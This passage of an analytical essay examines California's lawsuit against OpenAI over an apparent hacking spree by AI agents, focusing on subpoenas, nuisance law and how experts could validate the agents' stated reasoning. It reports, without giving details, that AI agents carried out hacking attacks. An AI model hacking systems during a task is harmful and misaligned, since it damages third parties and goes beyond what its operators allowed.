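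California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and a judge can learn more about that from managers' emails than from any agent's reasoning. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

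Kroll warned against treating harm from software as a nuisance, like pollution that nobody could foresee, because this excuses the makers in advance. California uses nuisance law but avoids his objection by arguing that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack.

The dispute also shows how hard it can be to get the evidence. At a 2018 panel discussion, Eben Moglen said that authorities with the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence, could get companies' data without much difficulty. Gilpin wanted the data from an accident to go at least to the people involved and to researchers who could compare different explanations of it. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that California issued subpoenas but alleges it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, getting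 the data was harder than Moglen expected.

He also said that companies cooperate with the US road safety agency partly because they do not expect it to use their data to establish liability. A lawsuit removes that assurance. Suing may get the state more evidence about this attack but make other companies more reluctant to report their own.

Even with the transcripts, California would need experts to show that the agents' stated reasons were the real ones. Judges already exclude technical evidence that lacks proper validation. Deeks mentions a case in which a defence lawyer persuaded a judge that earlier studies had not sufficiently validated a risk score for young offenders. A judge could also order OpenAI to restore the encrypted model so that experts for both sides could run the replay that METR could not.
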